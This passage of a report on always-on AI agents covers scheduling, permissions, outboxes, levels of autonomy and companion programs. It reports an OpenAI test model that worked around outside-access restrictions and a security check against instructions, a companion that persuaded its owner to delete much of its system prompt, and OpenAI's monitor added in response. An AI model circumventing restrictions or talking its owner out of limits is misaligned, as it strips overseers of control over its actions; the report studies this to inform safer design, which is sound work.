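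Such remedies can become unnecessary when the model changes. According to *The Agentic Runtime*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as its context window filled, so Anthropic's harness reset the context. Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this, and the resets became useless. An owner who changes models therefore has to test all the safeguards again, including those that worked with the old model.

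No published experiment appears to have compared the same heartbeat agent in fresh and shared sessions. Jin and colleagues leave context management to future work. A fresh session is the better default for checks that don't depend on the conversation, since it is far cheaper and exposes the agent to less content. For other checks, an owner can have the agent write a short dated note whenever something changes during a conversation, and load that note at each check.

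### Permissions and the outbox

Scheduled agents need access to accounts when their owner isn't there to log in. In June 2026, Anthropic added schedules and protected keys to its hosted agents, according to Tech Times' *Claude Managed Agents Add Cron Schedules and Credential Vaults* (2026). A key works like a password for programs. The harness keeps the keys in a vault and uses them on the agent's behalf, without exposing them to the agent in readable form. This prevents a manipulated agent from revealing a key, but an agent with permission to send email can still send the wrong message.

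Timers also create a problem with permission, because, as Ding and colleagues note, an action authorized last week may no longer be allowed today. For example, Maria might schedule monthly payments to a printing company and then switch to another, so the harness should check that she still permits each payment when it falls due.

An outbox separates preparing something from sending it. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, quotes OpenAI's description of its Dots, which look for useful work in the background with read-only tools. One early tester's Dot noticed a forgotten invoice, prepared it and sent it after he approved. In the setup that Tom's Guide describes, Claude drafts email replies every hour, but the user has to review and send each one. Both accounts describe a product working as intended, and neither gives an error rate. An outbox would have held back the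 AI Village's thank-you emails if someone had read the drafts. It wouldn't have saved Yue's mail, because an outbox only holds outgoing messages and doesn't block deletions. Permissions therefore also have to cover actions that produce no message.

### Failures and answers

"Tested" in this table means that researchers compared agents with and without the measure, or with an alternative to it.

| Failure | Design answer | What it costs | Evidence |
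|---|---|---|---|
| Two events start competing runs | One inbox, with one worker per agent | Later events wait | Recommended by Anthropic |
| A crash loses an event | Durable list with a status for each event | A repeated run may repeat an action | Recommended; Cloudflare sells a version |
| The same event arrives twice | A unique identifier for each event | Misses two different events about one matter | Recommended |
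| Most checks find nothing | A program watches and wakes the model | May filter out something important | Tested by Maldaner and colleagues and in *HiMe*; large savings, mixed accuracy |
| The agent sleeps too long | Recurring scheduled jobs | More runs, and sometimes worse forecasts | Tested by Jin and colleagues; better on two browser tasks |
| The agent forgets to set its next wake-up | Fallback wake-up | One extra run | In Claude Code; no published test |
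| The agent keeps a poor strategy | Several copies, of which the best continues | 1.61 times the cost | Tested by Jin and colleagues; helped in one of two tasks |
| A forgotten loop keeps running | Seven-day expiry | Ends wanted loops too | In Claude Code; no published test |
| Background reading enters the conversation | Isolated session | The agent misses recent remarks | In OpenClaw; cost estimated, effect on pollution untested |
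| Compaction drops a restriction | Fixed instruction file or permanent log | The file uses context; someone must consult the log | Recommended |
| An old permission no longer applies | Check permission at the time of the action | May block wanted work until the owner responds | Recommended |
| The agent sends something unwanted | Read-only background tools and an outbox | The owner has to review drafts | In several products; no error rates |

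## How much a standing agent should decide by itself

Permissions and outboxes let an owner limit an agent, but someone has to choose the limits. Maria's agent saves her little work if it asks before every step, but if it never asks, she may hear about its mistakes from a client. From early 2025 to late 2026, researchers and companies disagreed about how much an agent should decide when nobody is watching it.

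### The case against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems on five levels by how much of the work the model controls. All four researchers work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The table applies the levels to Maria's office.

| Level | What the model controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | A program prints the model's summary of each message |
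| Router | Which path the program takes | The model marks a message as urgent, and the program forwards it |
| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what inputs | The model chooses to look up Thursday in the calendar |
| Multi-step agent | What happens next, and whether to continue | The agent checks the mail and the calendar and then decides whether to alert Maria |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | The agent writes a program to sort her mail and starts it |

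Their main claim is that the risk to people grows with the control a user gives up. Language models make errors at every level of autonomy, but in a multi-step agent one error becomes the input to the next step. As long as developers write all the code an agent can run, they can prevent some harms in advance, for example by blocking contact with third parties. An agent that writes its own code can cause breaches the developers did not foresee and may get around their restrictions. People also tend to trust a system that is usually right, even when it is wrong.

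Mitchell and colleagues compare this with a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people cross-checked separate warning systems and found the error.

Supporters of full autonomy reply that such systems could make up for human error and irrationality, and that very capable ones could help with problems like hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over even the most capable system. They find no clear benefit in full autonomy and prefer semi-autonomous agents. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (July 2025) also argues against full autonomy.

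The researchers support this position with statements about agents from products, surveys, case studies and news reports, which they sorted by the values at stake, such as privacy and safety. This method can identify ways autonomy might do harm, but it can't show how often it does.

Their definition also leaves out much of what matters for a polling agent, because it covers how an agent carries out a task but not who chooses the task, which the owner of a standing agent also has to decide. The AI Village's agents sent unwanted thank-you emails, which an agent can do without writing any code. A coding assistant that writes and runs one short program at its user's request would belong in the bottom row of the table, even on a computer with no network connection. The definition in their text is narrower than the table, because it covers only code that goes "beyond predefined constraints". Under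 it, an agent that writes its own code inside firm limits is still semi-autonomous.

### Whether people check

Human control protects people only if they use it well. The people in control in 1980 had a second set of instruments to check, but an owner who approves an agent's request often has only the agent's description of what it is about to do.

Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accept 93% of the permission requests it shows them. That rate would be right if 93% of the requests were harmless and users rejected the rest, so it doesn't by itself show that users are careless. To tell whether they are, one would need to know what share of the harmful requests they accept.

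Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, gives more detailed figures on supervision. It covers millions of interactions, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent proceed without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 or more do so in over 40%. Yet the rate at which users interrupt the agent also rises with experience, from 5% to about 9%.

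These two trends fit together if experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch for signs of trouble. Watching is a sensible way to supervise a coding agent during the working day, but not an agent that wakes at 03:00. One of the runs in Maria's office lasted 22 seconds, so it would have ended before she could open her laptop. For most runs of a standing agent, she can only set limits beforehand and review the results afterward.

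### Initiative within limits

Most developers of always-on agents want the agent to take some initiative within limits its owner sets. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* explains that an agent has to work autonomously to be useful, but people need meaningful control over it to keep it secure. Anthropic therefore lets users decide whether the agent may take each kind of action always, only with approval, or never.

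The best argument for this approach is that the possible damage depends more on the action than on what prompted it. Maria's agent does little harm by reading her calendar unasked, even if it had no reason to look. Deleting a client's contract does the same harm whether the agent chose to do it or a stranger's email prompted it.

GenericAgent is an agent that can operate a computer's browser, files and command line. In an overnight session that its developers described in April 2026, the harness started the agent without a task after the user had been away for more than 30 minutes. A preset policy allowed it to inspect the computer, write reports, make tools and carry out reversible maintenance, but not to publish anything, make payments or make destructive changes.

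Over more than 15 rounds, the agent found a share-trading program using 939 network ports and 509 MB of memory at three in the morning. It reviewed the programs that start with the computer and wrote three small tools to monitor ports, running programs and startup items. It visited technology websites and summarized what was popular. It found two known security flaws in one of the 294 installed Python packages. Finally, it corrected inconsistent names among its history files.

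The security flaws were probably worth reporting. The other results are harder to judge, because the developers describe what the agent did but not whether the user wanted it. They chose the case from more than 500 sessions to show a range of abilities, and say it does not represent average behavior.

When GenericAgent has no list of tasks to explore, it makes one by scoring possible tasks with the formula

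$$S=0.3B+0.2D+0.3U+0.2I.$$

$B$ (breadth) is high if the agent has few skills in that area, $D$ (depth) if the task improves a skill it often uses, $U$ if the model expects the result to be useful, and $I$ if the technique is new. Each runs up to 10. If the area contains $s$ skills and the average area contains $\bar s$, then

$$B=10\times\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{s}{\bar s+1}\right).$$

Suppose Maria's agent used this formula to compare two tasks. The first would improve a script it often uses for her invoices, in an area where it has five skills, the average number per area. With $B\approx1.7$, $D=5$, $U=9$ and $I=1$, this task scores 4.4. The second would try out a new technique in an area where the agent has no skills and Maria has no interest. With $B=10$, $D=0$, $U=1$ and $I=10$, it scores higher, at 5.3.

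GenericAgent's formula ranks tasks against each other but never against doing nothing, so the agent works on an idle night even when no task is worthwhile. It partly corrects for this later. If a task scored above 8 but the resulting skill has been used fewer than three times after 30 days, the agent takes 10% off the weight of the factor that contributed most to the score. Counting uses is better than asking the model to grade its own work. But the counters also go up when the agent finishes one of its own exploration tasks, so part of the count may reflect the agent's activity rather than the owner's needs. The developers call the adjustment preliminary and say they don't yet have enough long-term data to know whether it works.

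Limiting a standing agent to reversible changes is sensible but leaves two gaps. First, somebody has to notice a change before it can be reversed, and a monitoring program left running overnight can go unnoticed, as Ash's background programs might have. Second, the limit allows browsing, which changes nothing on the computer but exposes the agent to text from strangers that may end up in its memory.

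Something outside the model also needs to enforce the policy. GenericAgent can write and run its own programs, which its developers say could in theory replace all its other tools, so it could also write a program that publishes or deletes something. If only the prompt forbids this, the agent fits Mitchell and colleagues' description of full autonomy quite closely, whereas blocking it in the operating system makes the same agent semi-autonomous.

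### When unasked help is worth it

An agent allowed to take the initiative has to judge when its owner would welcome help. Lu and colleagues presented an early benchmark of this ability, *Proactive Agent*, at a machine-learning conference in 2025, aiming to move agents from answering requests to offering assistance.

Any such test has to count both *needless help*, which nobody wanted, and *missed help*, which the owner would have welcomed. Neither error rate means much alone, because an agent can avoid needless help by always staying silent and missed help by always speaking up.

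Research on software that shares the initiative with its user offers a rule for balancing the errors. As *A Life of Its Own* summarizes it, an interruption is justified only when its expected value is greater than its cost. Let $p$ be the probability that the owner wants the action, $B$ the benefit if so, and $C$ the cost if not. (This $B$ has nothing to do with breadth.) Acting is worth more than doing nothing if

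$$pB-(1-p)C>0,\quad\text{which means}\quad p>\frac{C}{B+C}.$$

Suppose a warning about a calendar clash saves Maria ten minutes if she wants it and wastes one minute if she doesn't. Her agent should warn her if the chance that she wants the warning is above 9%. Deleting old mail might save her one minute if she wants it gone and lose her an hour if she doesn't, so the agent should delete it only if the chance that she wants it gone is above 98%. This difference is a good reason to set permissions for each action instead of one level of autonomy for everything.

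The agent can also ask first. If a question costs the owner $a$ and she always answers correctly, asking is worth $pB-a$. It is the best choice when

$$\frac{a}{B}<p<1-\frac{a}{C}.$$

If reading a request takes Maria half a minute, her agent should ask before deleting an email when it is between 50% and about 99% sure she wants it deleted. Below 50%, it should leave the email alone, and above about 99%, it could delete it without asking.

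This changes if she approves requests without reading them. Suppose she approves every deletion she wants but also half of those she doesn't. Asking is then worth $pB-a-\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)C$, and with the same figures it is never the best choice. The agent should delete the mail without asking if it is more than 98% sure she wants it deleted, and otherwise leave it alone. Approval requests are therefore less useful the less carefully people read them, and people may read them less carefully if an agent asks too often.

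Earlier tests give some idea of how often agents make each error. In *SentinelBench*, GPT-5.4 with the sleep tool failed 6 of the 20 tasks that only required waiting, partly because of reports nobody had asked for. When Kozachek and Srivastava told agents to see what needed doing, the agents missed 41% of their chances to help if the owner only wanted to hear about problems, and about 97% if she wanted them fixed. The rate of missed help thus depends heavily on what the owner wanted, which the instruction didn't specify.

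### Whether better models need fewer limits

In its November 2026 guide to always-on agents, Anthropic says that the latest models more reliably interpret what users want and check in at the right time. If that is true, owners could safely remove some limits. An approval step that made sense for a model that misread one message in ten would waste time if the model misread only one in ten thousand. Similarly, Anthropic says that a harness's rules reflect assumptions about what a model can't do, and can become "dead weight" when the model improves.

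The guide illustrates falling prices with a benchmark result but gives no comparable figure for better judgment. Anthropic's February study of Claude Code provides indirect evidence. According to ai-agent-economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode*, the agent stops to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupt it. So it does check in, but an agent that asked a pointless question at every step would have an even higher ratio. The ratio also doesn't compare older models with newer ones.

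The study also found that the longest stretches of work nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45 (CFA UK, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*). Only one stretch in a thousand lasts longer than these, and the median is 45 seconds. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them.

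It could equally mean that users became more willing to let the agent run, whether or not it deserved that trust. The trend also reversed somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suspects this was partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February, and partly because people returned from the holidays to more tightly defined work. Run length therefore depends on who uses the agent and for what, which makes it a poor measure of the model's judgment.

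A model's ability to do long tasks doesn't settle how long it should work alone. METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, estimated that a model could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Claude Code's longest stretches of working alone lasted about 42 minutes. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, as reproduced by The Greek Courier (2026), Anthropic warns against comparing the two figures directly, because METR's measures how hard a task is for a person and comes from tests with no interruptions or real consequences.

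Researchers could get more direct evidence by giving older and newer models the same tasks, including some where the agent should ask a question at a certain point. They could then count the necessary questions each model failed to ask and the unnecessary ones it asked.

A more capable model can also create problems that a weaker one didn't. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one test, it was instructed to post its results only in the company's chat, while the task's public rules called for publishing them. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access and then published them. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle. In another case, the model got around a security check through steps that could each look acceptable alone. OpenAI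 paused internal use after incidents like these.

These agents had assigned tasks, so the incidents are evidence about persistence, not about what agents do when they can choose their own goals. They still matter for standing agents, which have far more time to keep trying. If Maria's outbox held back a message to the printer, an agent with a standing goal of cheaper printing could look for another route in every later run. Permissions for individual actions might not stop it, because a series of permitted actions can have a result she would have forbidden.

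The incidents also weaken the argument that better models need fewer limits. The earlier models stayed within their restrictions partly because they were less persistent, so their compliance is weak evidence of good judgment. A more persistent model needs better judgment just to keep the overall risk the same.

OpenAI's response still gives some support to people who expect better models to be safer. The company found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept their behavior within bounds for longer. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session and can pause it until the user has looked at what happened, and it made long sessions easier to inspect.

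OpenAI tested the monitor by rerunning a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI gives no counts, and the model may not have misbehaved in the same way in the reruns. By the date of the post, OpenAI had restored limited access and seen no serious circumvention for several weeks, which is a short record for agents intended to run for months.

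### Silence by code, by prompt or by default

*A Life of Its Own*, from November 2026, shows how developers settle these questions, often without the user knowing. The researchers read the code of twelve open-source projects, including four companion programs and four assistants, without running any of them. The companions and assistants use the same parts, such as memory and heartbeats, but differ in what counts as a reason to contact the user and in what can stop a message. The table shows five of the projects.

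| Program | Reason for an unasked message | What can keep it silent |
|---|---|---|
| Miru (companion) | A long silence or an unanswered message | Code checks whether the user has recently been active |
| N.E.K.O (companion) | An invitation to play a small game | Code pauses contact after the user says goodbye |
| dylan-heartbeat (companion add-on) | A set period without a message from the user | The model has to return a marker |
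| Sentient (assistant) | A suggestion that a model judges useful | Code holds notifications during quiet hours |
| GAIA (assistant) | A reminder or a task it is tracking | A prompt tells the model to end a mistaken run without notifying the user |

A user can dismiss an assistant's message because it is useless. A companion's greeting isn't meant to be useful, so declining it may feel more like rejecting someone than turning off a feature. The harm done by a needless message is therefore harder to measure for a companion than for Maria's assistant.

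An agent's choice to rest can affect its later wake-ups. When the companion program pulse wakes its model and the model chooses to rest, the harness saves a short note about the quiet period, and later heartbeats include it. dylan-heartbeat also writes diary entries about the times it chose not to send a message, but *A Life of Its Own* found no code that feeds them back to the model.

Systems range from enforcing a user's refusal as a firm rule to only noting it in a file. In N.E.K.O, declining a game makes the program wait longer before the next invitation. GAIA's prompt includes an instruction not to repeat an offer the user has declined, which works only if the model complies. Miru's account of the relationship includes how the user responded to its earlier messages, and the researchers found no code that shows this record to the user.

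These differences help determine who is responsible for an unwanted message. If Sentient sends one, the developer's checks failed to cover the situation. If GAIA does, the model did not follow its prompt, and the developer chose to rely on a prompt. If dylan-heartbeat does, the program may be working as designed, because it sends nearly anything the model writes unless the model returns the marker for silence.

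People can also attribute too much to the agent. The researchers interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions, nine of whom described them as romantic partners. One woman had set a timer to wake her companion. After a scheduled wake-up, it searched the website of a school she had once mentioned with regret. She knew the wake-up was programmed but thought the companion had decided for itself what to do next. The researchers found the same pattern in the code, where a timer starts the model and the model chooses what to do. They warn that a result produced jointly by a developer, a user and a model can look like the agent's own decision, which makes it harder to hold anyone accountable.

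Owners often set limits only after an agent had done damage. One participant gave her companion read-only access to files after it had changed some and broken its own messaging connection. Owners could also remove limits at the agent's request, as when another participant deleted much of her system prompt at her companion's "strong suggestion". Even a limit enforced by code offers weak protection if the agent can persuade its owner to remove it.

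The researchers recommend controls that don't depend on the model's cooperation: confirmation for individual actions, read-only modes, refusals stored as rules, and silence unless the model clearly chooses to send something. They don't think users should have to read everything an agent writes. Several participants limited their oversight out of respect, including one who rarely interfered with what her companion wrote in its diary. But users should always be able to inspect and correct what an agent records about them, and to inspect what it does to other people. One participant had connected an email account so that her companion could write to real people as pen pals without her reading the letters.
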